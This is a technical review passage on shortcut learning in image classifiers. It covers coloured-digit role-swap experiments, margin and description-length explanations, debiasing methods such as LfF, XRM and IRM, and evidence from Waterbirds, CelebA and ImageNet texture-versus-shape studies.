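With 99% of images aligned, 2*q* − 1 is 0.98. Colour therefore misleads a network learning digits if colour is more than about 2% stronger than the digit, and the digit misleads a network learning colours only if the reverse is true. These conditions cannot both hold, so the theorem predicts that one network will be misled and the other will not, unless the two strengths are nearly equal. But the theorem covers only the start of training. If colour were ten times as strong as the digit, the theorem would predict that colour misleads the network whenever more than 55% of the images were aligned, yet networks trained with that level of bias normally recover.

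The table applies the other results to the swap.

| Result | Main assumptions | Does it predict the role swap? |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential decay of errors | Fixed kernel, squared error | Yes, if colour has a much larger eigenvalue and exceptions are rare |
| Eigenvalues from clusters | Very wide linear network, round Gaussian clusters | Not from cluster weights; yes if the colour means are further apart |
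| Availability bias in ReLU networks | Two very wide layers, tiny variance within classes, approximate kernel | The direction, if colour is more strongly amplified; not the size |
| Gradient starvation | Fixed kernel, two weakly coupled features, cross-entropy with weight decay | Yes, if colour is the stronger feature under both sets of labels |
| Dependence on one linear direction | One hidden layer, linearly separable classes | Only for a shortcut without exceptions |
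| Shortcut before XOR | Two-layer ReLU network, SGD, very rare exceptions | The harmful half, if colour is like the linear feature and the digit like XOR |

The XOR theorem does not cover the half of the swap in which the third entry is the label and XOR is the shortcut. The same reasoning suggests that the network would have no trouble there. It would still learn the linear feature first, and because that feature would now be right on every example, no errors would push the network towards XOR.

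According to most of the theorems, then, the result of the role swap depends on whether colour is the stronger feature in the images, whichever feature the label follows. The pixel variances suggest that it is, but they come from a two-class dataset, while Nam and colleagues swapped the roles in the ten-class version. A direct test would be to measure the kernel's availability for colours and for digits in the ten-class dataset before training, and check whether the difference predicts how much harm each feature does as a shortcut.

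## Explanations from margins and description length

A network that learns colour first could stop using it once it has learned shapes, so the order in which it learns the two features does not determine which one it relies on in the end. Two theories address which feature the trained network uses. In one, training favours the rule that separates the examples using the smallest weights, and in the other, it favours the rule that gives the shortest description of the labels.

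### Why training widens margins

The *margin* of an example, written *m* in the theory of gradient starvation, is the network's output multiplied by the label, which is +1 or −1. Cross-entropy, log(1 + *e*⁻ᵐ), keeps falling as *m* grows but never reaches zero. A network that already classifies every training example correctly can therefore still reduce its loss by scaling up its weights.

As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins dominate the loss. Two examples with margins of 1 and 2 have losses of 0.31 and 0.13. If the weights of a linear model grow tenfold, the margins become 10 and 20, and the first loss is about 22,000 times the second. Gradient descent therefore turns the weights towards the *max-margin* solution, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a given size. Equivalently, this solution has the smallest weights that give every example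 a margin of at least 1.

*Position* (2026) summarises the evidence for this. Mathematicians have proved it for linear models and extended it to deep networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. In networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR, margins keep growing after the training error reaches zero.

### How small weights can favour a shortcut

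In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that the preference for wide margins produces shortcut learning even when the core feature determines every label. Their inputs are lists of 300 numbers. One number, the core feature, is the label, +1 or −1. Another, the shortcut, is ten times as large and has the same sign as the label in 90% of training examples. The other 298 are random noise.

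In one experiment, a linear model was trained on 1,000 examples and tested on data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The model classified all its training examples correctly but scored below 40% on the test, even after 50,000 epochs. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of the others. A rule that used only the core number would have made no mistakes. The model had fewer weights than training examples, so this failure does not require spare capacity.

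A model can rely on the shortcut instead of the core number because doing so can take smaller weights. To give every example a margin of 1, a rule based on the core number needs a weight of 1. The shortcut needs a weight of only 0.1, because its values are ten times as large, but it gets the exceptions wrong. The model can correct these with small weights on the noise, chosen to match the noise in those examples. If there are many noise entries, the noise in one example hardly resembles the noise in another, so the corrections barely affect the rest of the data.

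With *k* exceptions and *d* noise entries, the corrections add about 4*k*/*d* to the sum of squared weights. Ten exceptions and 10,000 noise entries would raise the sum from about 0.01 to about 0.014, compared with 1 for the core rule. Memorising a few exceptions then adds much less to the sum than using the feature that explains them.

Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution gives the shortcut more influence than the core feature if exceptions make up less than a tenth of the *n* training examples, the shortcut's values are large enough, and *d* is at least a constant times *k* log(3*n*). In their experiment, *k* log(3*n*) is about 800 and *d* is about 300, so the theorem probably does not cover it. The effect seems to extend beyond those conditions, and a two-layer network trained on similar data also scored below 40%.

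Nagarajan and colleagues had made a related argument for real images, where no single value identifies the digit. They observed that a max-margin classifier based on core features needs larger weights as the training set grows. Classifying every image by shape then takes larger weights than classifying most by colour and using shape only for the exceptions. Puli and colleagues object that putting some weight on the shortcut does not necessarily cause errors. In one of their runs, a linear model gave the shortcut some weight and still classified every test example correctly.

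The margin theory can reproduce the role swap. If the label follows the large-valued number, a weight of 0.1 on that number is enough to give every example the required margin, and adding the small-valued number does not help. The small-valued number is therefore a harmless shortcut, whereas the large-valued number is a harmful one when the label follows the small-valued number instead. Applying this to coloured digits requires assuming that colour produces larger differences in the network's inputs or activations than shape does, much as the kernel theory assumes that colour has the larger eigenvalue.

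The theory also implies that penalising large weights can lower test accuracy. In the linear experiment, a very weak penalty raised test accuracy to only about 50%, and stronger penalties made it lower than with no penalty. Truong and Truong instead assume that the shortcut rule needs the larger weights, so in their theory weight decay removes shortcuts.

### Equal margins as a remedy

When a core feature determines the label, a rule that uses only that feature can give every example the same margin. A rule that also uses the shortcut gives larger margins to examples where the shortcut agrees with the label than to those where it conflicts. Puli and colleagues prove that, with more examples than input dimensions, any linear rule with equal margins on their data must ignore both the shortcut and the noise.

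They therefore tested four losses that start to rise again once a margin becomes too large. One is spectral decoupling, the output penalty from the work on gradient starvation. Another replaces the margin *m* in the cross-entropy formula with *m*(1 − σ(*m*/*T*)), where σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵘ) and *T* sets the scale. This loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.28*T*.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. CivilComments is a set of online comments in which the label is toxicity and the shortcut is the mention of a demographic group. The researchers chose the settings either with or without shortcut labels.

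| Dataset | Shortcut labels used to choose settings | Ordinary training | Range across the four losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Yes | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% |
| Waterbirds | No | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |
| CelebA | Yes | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% |
| CelebA | No | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
| CivilComments | Yes | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% |
| CivilComments | No | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

All four losses helped on every dataset, although each figure averages only two runs. But none removed the problem. On a version of CelebA with equal groups, and so without the shortcut, the loss with the *T* setting reached 89%, about ten points more than on the biased data.

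Puli and colleagues also use spectral decoupling to question the theory of gradient starvation. That theory assumes that different training examples are nearly perpendicular, which is false for their lists of numbers because examples with the same shortcut value closely resemble one another. Spectral decoupling still gave 100% test accuracy on those lists, a result that the theory does not cover but equal margins can explain.

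Their explanation of learning rates is less well supported. On CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training varied by more than 20 points depending on the learning rate and weight decay. They suggest that high values make training unstable and so keep the margins from growing. Barsbey and colleagues gave almost the opposite explanation, that a high learning rate makes the network confident sooner, so training focuses more on the examples it gets wrong. Neither group tested its proposed mechanism in isolation.

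### Shortcuts without wide margins

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* argues that networks trained with squared error still learn shortcuts. In its analysis of Gaussian clusters, the best linear predictor under squared error already gives larger weights to larger clusters. Squared error is lowest when every margin is exactly 1, so minimising it does not widen margins indefinitely. If the paper is right, wide margins cannot be the only cause of shortcut learning.

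The paper extends this to spectral decoupling. A very strong penalty keeps all the outputs near zero, where the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the output is almost the same size for every example. The weights shrink, but their proportions approach those of the squared-error solution. The decision boundary therefore approaches the squared-error boundary, and controlling the margins moves it no further than that.

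These results are compatible with the theorem about equal margins. In the data of Puli and colleagues, the core feature matches the label exactly, so a linear rule can give all the examples equal margins. When the clusters have some spread, no linear rule can do this, and the best compromise gives more weight to the common clusters. The disagreement is therefore about how close the core feature in real data is to being noiseless.

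In the paper's coloured-digit experiments, a two-layer network scored about 92% on decorrelated images whether it trained with cross-entropy, squared error or spectral decoupling. It scored over 98% on the original MNIST, but a network trained on decorrelated coloured digits would have been a better control.

The results on photographs are weaker evidence. The researchers defined a "shortcut label" for each combination of class and shortcut as the answer the network usually gave in its test predictions. The predictions matched this label on about 83% of Waterbirds images and the true label on about 82%. For CelebA, the figures were 95.3% and 95.1%. The gaps are small, and the researchers had chosen the shortcut label to fit the predictions. Average accuracy can also hide the worst-group improvements that Puli and colleagues found.

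A preference for small weights can produce shortcuts under squared error too. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study linear regression with a penalty on the squared weights. Suppose that shape and colour are each +1 or −1, the label equals the shape, and the two have correlation α. With a penalty of strength τ, the best weights are

shape: (1 + τ − α²)/[(1 + τ)² − α²]; colour: ατ/[(1 + τ)² − α²].

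Without a penalty, the weight on colour is zero. If 99% of examples are aligned, α is 0.98, and a penalty of 0.1 gives weights of 0.56 on shape and 0.39 on colour. Two moderate weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight, so the penalty spreads the weight over both features.

In their theory, the penalty that gives the best accuracy on ordinary test data lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on the shortcut. They also found that a two-layer network trained with almost no penalty still relied on colour in a task with coloured zeros and ones. To explain this, they analysed a very wide network with fixed random weights in its first layer. Its nonlinear units have the same effect as a penalty in linear regression, even when the experimenter adds no penalty. Maximising margins may therefore be one case of a more general preference for small weights.

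### Counting bits instead of weights

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* measures cost in bits. It applies the *minimum description length* principle, according to which the best rule for a dataset is the one that allows the shortest complete description of it. Imagine sending the labels of *N* images to someone who already has the images. The sender can first describe a rule for predicting the labels, then send the information that the rule leaves out. The total cost is

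bits to describe the rule + *N* × average bits per label that the rule leaves unexplained.

The second part is the cross-entropy loss, measured in bits and summed over the dataset, so ordinary training already reduces it. The first part does not appear in the loss, but the theory assumes that networks behave as if they minimised the sum of both parts.

Suppose, with invented lengths, that a colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and is right 85% of the time, while a shape rule takes 2,000 bits and is right 95% of the time. For two classes, encoding each label given a rule with accuracy *a* takes another −*a* log₂ *a* − (1 − *a*) log₂(1 − *a*) bits. This is 0.610 bits for colour and 0.286 for shape.

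| Training images | Total bits with colour rule | Total bits with shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 710 | 2,286 |
| 5,900 | about 3,700 | about 3,700 |
| 10,000 | 6,198 | 4,864 |
| 60,000 | 36,690 | 19,184 |

Shape takes 1,900 more bits to describe than colour but saves 0.323 bits on every label, so it gives the shorter total description after about 5,900 images. With fewer images, colour gives the shorter total and can become a harmful shortcut. If the accuracies are exchanged, colour is both simpler to describe and more accurate, so it gives the shorter total for any amount of data. Shape is then never favoured as a shortcut, which reproduces the asymmetry of the role swap.

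### Testing the predicted switching points

The researchers tested the theory on coloured digits from EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST. The network classifies each digit as below 5 or not. Each image comes from one of two environments with opposite links between colour and label, so colour is useful only if one environment is more common or the network can identify an image's environment. In some versions, the environment is marked by a watermark, a pattern of black and white pixels along the image's right edge. Each environment has its own bank of patterns, and larger banks take more bits to learn.

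To estimate the description length of a rule, the researchers trained networks on growing sets of images in which only one feature was useful. They measured how many bits each network needed to encode labels it had not yet seen, then added up the excess over what the fully trained network needed. If a network needed 0.7 extra bits for each of the first 200 labels and none afterwards, its rule would have a description length of 140 bits. A feature is "simple" in this sense if this kind of network can learn it from few examples.

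They then trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers on datasets of different sizes and shuffled one feature at a time to see which one each network relied on. In one experiment, colour matched the label in 75% of images and the digit matched it in all of them. The networks relied on colour when trained on small datasets and on the digit when trained on larger ones.

In another experiment, more data made the networks less robust. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so the digit could predict at most 85% of them. Colour was useless on its own because the environments were equally common, but each environment had 50 watermarks, and a network that used them together with colour could predict every label. Networks relied most on the digit at intermediate dataset sizes, where they had too little data to learn this more complex shortcut. With more data they switched to the shortcut,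 which would fail on images from a new environment, whereas the digit would remain as reliable as before.

Across versions with different amounts of noise and numbers of watermarks, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The points also lay close to the line where the two are equal, which rules out a large constant error that the correlation would not reveal. Real networks switched more gradually than the theory predicts, probably because they can combine features near the switching point.

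This is strong evidence that the number of examples needed to learn each feature separately helps predict which one a network uses when they compete. However, it comes from one small type of network and one family of artificial images. The number of bits needed to learn a rule also depends on the training procedure. To explain why a different learning rate changes the outcome on the same dataset, a researcher would have to measure the number of bits again at each rate. Pretraining fits the theory more naturally, since a network that already recognises birds needs fewer bits to learn a rule about them.

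### What the bit count implies for the usual datasets

In the ten-class coloured MNIST, shape fully determines the label. If the shape rule again takes 1,900 more bits to describe than the colour rule, the network would switch to shape at about 17,000 images when 99% are aligned and at about 130,000 when 99.9% are. With 60,000 training images, it would use shape at 99% alignment and colour at 99.9%. Barbano and colleagues found a similar reversal, but the description lengths here are invented, so the exact switching points are meaningless. The margin theory also predicts that more data helps at a fixed level of alignment, because the number of exceptions to memorise grows with the dataset.

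The standard binary Colored MNIST has no such switching point, because colour is simpler to describe than shape and also predicts the label better in the training environments. Adding more images from those environments therefore cannot make a rule based only on shape the better choice.

More data could still lead a network to add shape to the colour rule. Using both features leaves 0.511 bits per label unexplained, compared with 0.610 for colour alone. If shape again takes 2,000 bits to describe, adding it shortens the total description once there are more than about 20,000 images. But adding shape would change only the network's confidence, since the most accurate rule for these data always follows colour.

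## Debiasing methods tested with the roles exchanged

A debiasing method is meant to stop a network from relying on a shortcut. Unless the user specifies which feature is the shortcut, the method relies on a general assumption about shortcuts, usually that they are easier to learn than the core feature. Colour fits this assumption in the usual coloured-digit task, so a method can do well there without being able to distinguish a shortcut from a core feature. Making colour the core feature tests whether the method can distinguish them.

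### Training one network on another's mistakes

Nam and colleagues call their method Learning from Failure (LfF). It trains two networks together on the same images, as follows:

1. The first network minimises (1 − *p*^*q*)/*q*, where *p* is the probability it gives the right label and *q* is 0.7. The gradient is that of ordinary cross-entropy multiplied by *p*^*q*. An image with *p* = 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual gradient, and one with *p* = 0.001 keeps less than 1%. Training therefore reinforces whatever rule the network learns early, and exceptions to that rule have little influence.
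2. Each image gets a weight *W* = *L*_B/(*L*_B + *L*_D), where *L*_B and *L*_D are running averages of the cross-entropy losses of the first and second networks.
3. The second network minimises cross-entropy, with each image's loss multiplied by *W*.

Suppose the first network has a loss of 0.01 on aligned images and 5 on conflicting ones, while the second has a loss of 0.5 on both. Each aligned image then gets a weight of 0.02, and each conflicting image gets 0.91. If 99.5% of the images are aligned, the conflicting ones receive about 19% of the total weight instead of 0.5%.

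The table gives accuracy on decorrelated images when the digit is the label. Group DRO, unlike LfF, needs to know each image's colour.

| Aligned images in training | Ordinary training | LfF | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.63% | 85.39% | 84.50% |
| 98% | 62.29% | 80.48% | 76.30% |
| 99% | 50.34% | 74.01% | 71.33% |
| 99.5% | 35.34% | 63.39% | 59.67% |

At the 99.5% setting, LfF scored 63.5% on conflicting images, which implies about 62% on aligned ones. Colour therefore had little effect on the second network's accuracy, although accuracy on aligned images fell from nearly 100%.

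The gain depends on how biased the first network is. When Nam and colleagues trained it with ordinary cross-entropy at 99% alignment, it learned something about digits as well as colours, and the second network scored only 49.90%.

### What happens when colour is the core feature

Nam and colleagues did not test LfF with the digit as the shortcut. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) states that LfF fails in this case because the network learns colour first, but it gives no figures. How badly LfF would fail in the ten-class version is hard to predict. If colour determines every label, the first network should classify aligned and conflicting images equally well, so LfF would not give either group more weight.

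Lin and colleagues report that, in the binary version, LfF scored 21.2% on CMNIST, where shape is the core feature, and 74.2% on MCOLOR, where colour is. It did about seven points better than ordinary training on CMNIST and six points worse on MCOLOR. Label noise makes the failure on MCOLOR possible, because a network that follows colour is wrong on 15% of the training images, and LfF gives those images extra weight although colour is the right feature.

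*Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes LfF as a method for simple shortcuts, but noise can make it fail even when the shortcut is colour. On the original binary dataset, *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) reports 90.0% test accuracy for LfF with *q* = 0.7, although no rule based on shape can be expected to exceed 75%. The training accuracy was 15.0%, which shows that the second network had learned to predict the opposite of what the colour indicates.

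Putting too much weight on the first network's mistakes naturally leads the second network to predict the opposite of the label that colour indicates. With two classes, this rule is always right on images where colour gives the wrong label, while shape is right only 75% of the time. With ten classes, knowing that the colour is wrong rules out only one digit, so the second network still has to learn shapes. On MCOLOR, the opposite-colour rule would score 15%.

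### Cross-risk minimisation

Pezeshki and colleagues developed cross-risk minimisation (XRM) to divide a dataset into environments without any labels for the shortcut. Its procedure is:

1. Split the training images at random into two halves and train one of two "twin" networks on each.
2. At each step, find the class that the twin that did not train on an image considers most likely, and the probability *p* it gives that class. Replace the image's label with this class with probability (*p* − 1/*n*) × *n*/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of classes.
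3. After training, put an image in one environment if either twin misclassifies it according to its original label, and in the other environment if both are right.
4. Train a new network with group DRO, treating each combination of label and environment as a group.

With two classes, a prediction made with 50% confidence never changes a label, and one made with 90% confidence changes it 80% of the time. If both twins use colour, the replacement labels increasingly match the colours, which strengthens the colour rule. Pezeshki and colleagues choose the twins' settings by how many labels differ from the originals at the end, so this step doesn't need shortcut labels either.

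In the ideal split, colour predicts the label correctly for every image in one environment and incorrectly for every image in the other. A colour-only rule then scores 0% in its worst group, while a shape-only rule scores about 75% in every group, so group DRO favours shape. On the original binary dataset, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 69.7% with environments split this way. It reached only 10.1% with the original environments, because colour predicts the label better than shape in both.

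The table gives average test accuracy on the four binary versions.

| Version | Core feature | XRM with group DRO | Rule using only the core feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST | Shape | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| InverseCMNIST | Shape | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| InverseMCOLOR | Colour | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| MCOLOR | Colour | 0.57 | 0.85 |

XRM came close to the best rule when shape was the core feature but fell far short of it when colour was. Ordinary training did better than XRM on both colour versions and worse on both shape versions.

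The failure may be larger than these scores suggest. If the networks always predict the label indicated by both colour and shape when the two agree, the scores imply that XRM's predictions matched shape in about 94% of conflicts on CMNIST but only 37% on MCOLOR, although the pooled training data are the same. At the 94% rate, the MCOLOR score would be about 0.15 instead of 0.57. The scores for ordinary training in this comparison were inconsistent in the same way, so the choice of settings may have affected both methods.

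### Why pooled data cannot identify the core feature

Lin and colleagues use CMNIST and MCOLOR to prove that the problem is not limited to any one method. The pooled training data of CMNIST has the same distribution as that of MCOLOR, although shape causes the label in CMNIST and colour causes it in MCOLOR.

A method that receives only images and labels must therefore treat the two datasets alike. But a network must ignore colour to do well on the CMNIST test and ignore shape to do well on the MCOLOR test. A network that follows both cues whenever they agree cannot score above 45% on both tests, according to the formulas given earlier.

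Their general theorem extends this to any pooled data in which the shortcut is related to the label. The theorem treats the label's direct causes as the invariant features, and these could always include part of the shortcut. LfF and XRM can still work when their assumption about shortcuts is correct, but no one can confirm this from the pooled data.

This argument also applies to the ten-class version, unless the core feature is assumed never to disagree with the label. Under that assumption, the images whose digit and colour conflict identify the core feature, because their labels follow one or the other. Without it, the same images at 99% alignment could come from a process in which colour causes the label with 1% noise and the digit is an exact copy of the label.

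Several kinds of further information can show which feature is the shortcut. Lin and colleagues' method uses an additional variable, such as time or location, to find environments in which the shortcut's relation to the label changes. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) uses the order of the training images, where colour disagrees with the label in 10% of the first half and 40% of the second. *GRIT* (2025) uses 256 pairs of images that show the same digit in both colours, which marks colour as irrelevant. Pairs of different digits in the same colour would mark shape as irrelevant instead.

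Ordinary penalties on a model's weights do not distinguish shortcuts from causal features. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) analyses five penalties on linear models whose inputs mix shortcuts with unidentified causal features. When a shortcut and a causal feature are perfectly correlated, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights (L1) can move all the weight to the shortcut. A penalty on squared weights (L2) shrinks the weights of causal features as well as those of shortcuts. Two of the five penalties treat causal features differently, but they depend on estimates of which features are causal or how large their effects are.

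Contrary to another claim by Hong and colleagues, an L2 penalty can increase a shortcut's weight. In Bombari and Mondelli's two-feature example, the weight on colour is zero without a penalty and 0.39 with one. The proof by Hong and colleagues shows that certain combinations of weights shrink, which does not guarantee that each weight does.

### Using environment labels

Arjovsky and colleagues created the binary Colored MNIST to test *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which requires the experimenter to label the environments. IRM looks for a representation Φ of the image for which the same final classifier *w* is the best one in every environment:

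minimise Σₑ *R*ₑ(*w* ∘ Φ), where *w* must minimise *R*ₑ(*w* ∘ Φ) in each environment *e*.

Here, *R*ₑ is the average loss in environment *e*. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) illustrates the reasoning with a linear example in which regressing the label on its cause gives the same coefficients in every environment.

The exact problem is hard to solve, so the practical version, IRMv1, fixes the last step of the classifier as multiplication by *w* = 1. It adds a penalty if changing *w* would reduce the loss in any environment:

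minimise Σₑ [*R*ₑ(*f*) + λ(d*R*ₑ(*wf*)/d*w* at *w* = 1)²],

where *f* is the network's output and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose that *f* is *k* times a single cue, that cues and labels are +1 or −1, and that the loss is half the squared error. The derivative is then *k*(*k* − *r*ₑ), where *r*ₑ is the correlation between the cue and the label in environment *e*. The penalty is zero only if *k* equals *r*ₑ in every environment, or if *k* is zero and the network ignores the cue.

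| Dataset and cue | *r* in first environment | *r* in second environment | Non-zero *k* without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST, shape | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| CMNIST, colour | 0.6 | 0.8 | None |
| MCOLOR, shape | 0.6 | 0.4 | None |
| MCOLOR, colour | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The IRM penalty depends on whether a feature's correlation with the label is stable across environments, so in principle IRM keeps shape in one dataset and colour in the other.

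Arjovsky reports that IRM scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% on the test with the original dataset, while ordinary training scored 17.1% on the test. A network trained on greyscale digits scored about six points higher than IRM. Lin and colleagues tested IRM and environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) with the original roles and with the roles exchanged. EIIL infers environments from the errors of an ordinarily trained network, then applies invariant learning to them.

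The last two columns below are calculated from the training and test accuracies, allowing for mistakes on images where the cues agree and assuming that the network follows the same rule in training and testing.

| Method | CMNIST test | MCOLOR test | Conflicts in which it follows shape, CMNIST | Conflicts in which it follows shape, MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% | 15% | 15% |
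| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% | 87% | 90% |
| IRM | 66.4% | 84.7% | 85% | about 0% |

LfF and EIIL produced nearly the same rule on both datasets, as the impossibility argument predicts. Only IRM, which was given the true environment labels, switched from using shape to using colour.

### Problems with invariant risk minimisation

The original result needed careful tuning. *Fishr* (2021) reports that the settings came from a random search over 50 trials, which chose a λ of about 91,257. This value might have to be so large because the penalties that λ multiplies are small. By the calculation above, a colour rule with *k* = 0.7 gives derivatives of 0.07 and −0.07 in the two CMNIST environments, so each penalty, which is the squared derivative, is only about 0.005.

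The timing of the penalty also matters. According to *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem ?* (2020), the original version worked only if λ jumped to its high value after about 200 to 300 training steps. With batch normalisation, it worked consistently and did not need the jump. On an extended version of the dataset, the original algorithm did poorly no matter when λ jumped.

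More fundamentally, Kamath and colleagues found that a predictor can satisfy IRMv1 while still using the shortcut. In their variant with 10% label noise and colour errors of 20% and 25%, trained with squared error, the predictor 0.625 × shape + 0.331 × colour has zero penalty in both environments and a lower training loss than the best shape-only predictor. If colour is wrong 90% of the time at test, the mixed predictor's loss is about 0.38, compared with 0.18 for shape alone. Its answers still always follow shape, so in this example the shortcut changes the confidence of the predictions but not their accuracy.

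On the original Colored MNIST, Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 had a much lower test loss than ordinary training. But a network chosen by its results on the training environments would have had a notably worse test loss than a constant output of zero. The method may therefore find a good predictor without giving the experimenter a reliable way to select it.

A 2026 theory helps to explain both the tuning problems and the remaining use of colour. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, study how different penalties act on a feature whose influence is the product of two weights. For a single cue, the IRMv1 penalty expands to

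*k*²(*k* − *r*)² = *r*²*k*² − 2*rk*³ + *k*⁴.

If *k* is a product of two weights, these terms contain fourth, sixth and eighth powers of the weights. The pull towards a predictive shortcut contains only second powers, so it is stronger than the penalty when the weights are very small. In their analysis, a penalty that starts with fourth powers can shrink the shortcut's influence but cannot remove it at any finite strength. Because the middle term is negative, strengthening the penalty can also have irregular effects. Experiments on simple two-weight models confirmed this for IRM, and small ReLU networks behaved much the same, with some differences at high penalty strengths.

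IRM also depends on the choice of environments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a shortcut can look invariant if the environments do not vary the relevant factor. If colour were wrong on 15% of images in both CMNIST training environments, IRM would treat it as invariant and rely on it over shape. But variation is not always enough in practice. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tested IRM on another coloured MNIST with two choices of environments. Under one choice, the ratio of two colours for each label was 60:40 in the first environment and 40:60 in the second. IRM did no better than ordinary training under either choice, although training on greyscale images worked.

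A feature may be worth keeping even if its relation to the label is unstable. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) includes a version of Colored MNIST in which colour directly affects the label, but by different amounts in different environments. A method that accepts only stable relations would lose the information in colour, so the paper's method models the environments explicitly.

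The ten-class version presents a different problem for IRM. Arjovsky notes that if the same image has the same label probabilities in every environment, the complete image is already an invariant representation. This is true of the ten-class version because the digit always determines the label, so the IRM condition does not require the network to discard colour. With enough data, a large enough network would also learn to use the digit through ordinary training.

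Arjovsky suggests that invariance could still help when a network has more weights than training examples, but leaves this for future work. In both CMNIST and MCOLOR, colour predicts the training labels better than shape does. The scores on these two datasets therefore do not show whether IRM would help in the ten-class task, where colour is easier to learn than shape but no more predictive.

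## Evidence from natural images and language-model classifiers

Most networks in the coloured-digit experiments started from random weights and learned from images in which an experimenter had planted two cues. Photographs and text contain many overlapping cues, and a pretrained network can extract some of them before it sees the new labels. Both differences could change which cue the network relies on.

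### Birds, faces and backgrounds

Hermann and colleagues tested whether availability matters in photographs as it did in their synthetic data. They trained ResNet-18 networks on the standard Waterbirds task and on CelebA faces, with "attractive" as the label and smiling as the shortcut. In Waterbirds, they kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's predictivity.

As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on aligned images and fell on conflicting ones. The same happened with faces. A Bayes-optimal classifier, which weighs the two features only by how well they predict the label, changed far less. The researchers conclude that the background is more available than the bird. However, the training sets had only 1,200 images, so the networks may have recognised birds poorly. The comparison does not distinguish poor recognition of the bird from recognising it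 but giving it too little weight.

The researchers then changed the backgrounds while keeping their predictivity fixed. Networks correctly classified more birds on conflicting backgrounds when the background was grey, noisy, blurred or partly missing. Enlarging the bird also helped, although this makes the bird more available as well as hiding the background. Each type of change involved at least 500 training runs. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet was also sensitive to the changes when the researchers trained only its last layer. Pretraining made the networks less dependent on the background but did not remove the effect.

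*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* measured availability on Waterbirds and CelebA with a pretrained ResNet-18. It reports that the shortcut label has higher availability than the true label, despite predicting it imperfectly. The shortcut label is the network's usual answer for each kind of image, not the background alone. For Waterbirds, it is "waterbird" for a waterbird on water and "landbird" for everything else, and it agrees with the true label on 98.7% of training images. For CelebA, it is "blond" only for blond women and agrees on 99.1%.

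The table shows how often the network answered "waterbird" on test images.

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 92.7% | 47.2% |
| Landbird | 24.0% | 0.6% |

On average, changing the bird shifts these figures by about 58 percentage points, and changing the background shifts them by about 34. The network therefore relies on both, but more on the bird.

The availability results are also weak. On Waterbirds, the shortcut label's advantage after 1,000 updates was 0.018 with squared error (standard deviation 0.008 over five runs) and 0.015 with cross-entropy (standard deviation 0.045). The corresponding advantage for colour in coloured MNIST was about 0.10.

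Class imbalance could explain part of the difference. Most birds in the dataset are landbirds, and the landbird share is even larger under the shortcut label than under the true label. The same imbalance distorted the measure in the paper's experiment with smaller birds. The shortcut label's higher availability may therefore have little to do with water or land. The background changes made by Hermann and colleagues are better evidence that availability matters in photographs.

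### Texture and shape in ImageNet networks

In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet favour texture, while people favour shape. They made their 1,280 test pictures, such as the boat with the texture of a chair, by style transfer, which repaints one image in the style of another. Their measure of shape bias is

*n*ₛ/(*n*ₛ + *n*ₜ),

where *n*ₛ and *n*ₜ are the numbers of answers that match the shape and the texture. The result became the standard example of a cue preference in pretrained networks, but later work has questioned what it measures.

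Background texture is one problem in measuring shape bias. Wolff and Wolff removed it for a single network, and *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking it substantially raised the measured shape bias across 86 networks.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* suppresses one property of an ordinary photograph at a time instead of using images with conflicting cues. The researchers disrupted shape by cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the squares. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up smaller parts. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the images into 16 categories. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy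 on the unaltered photographs.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

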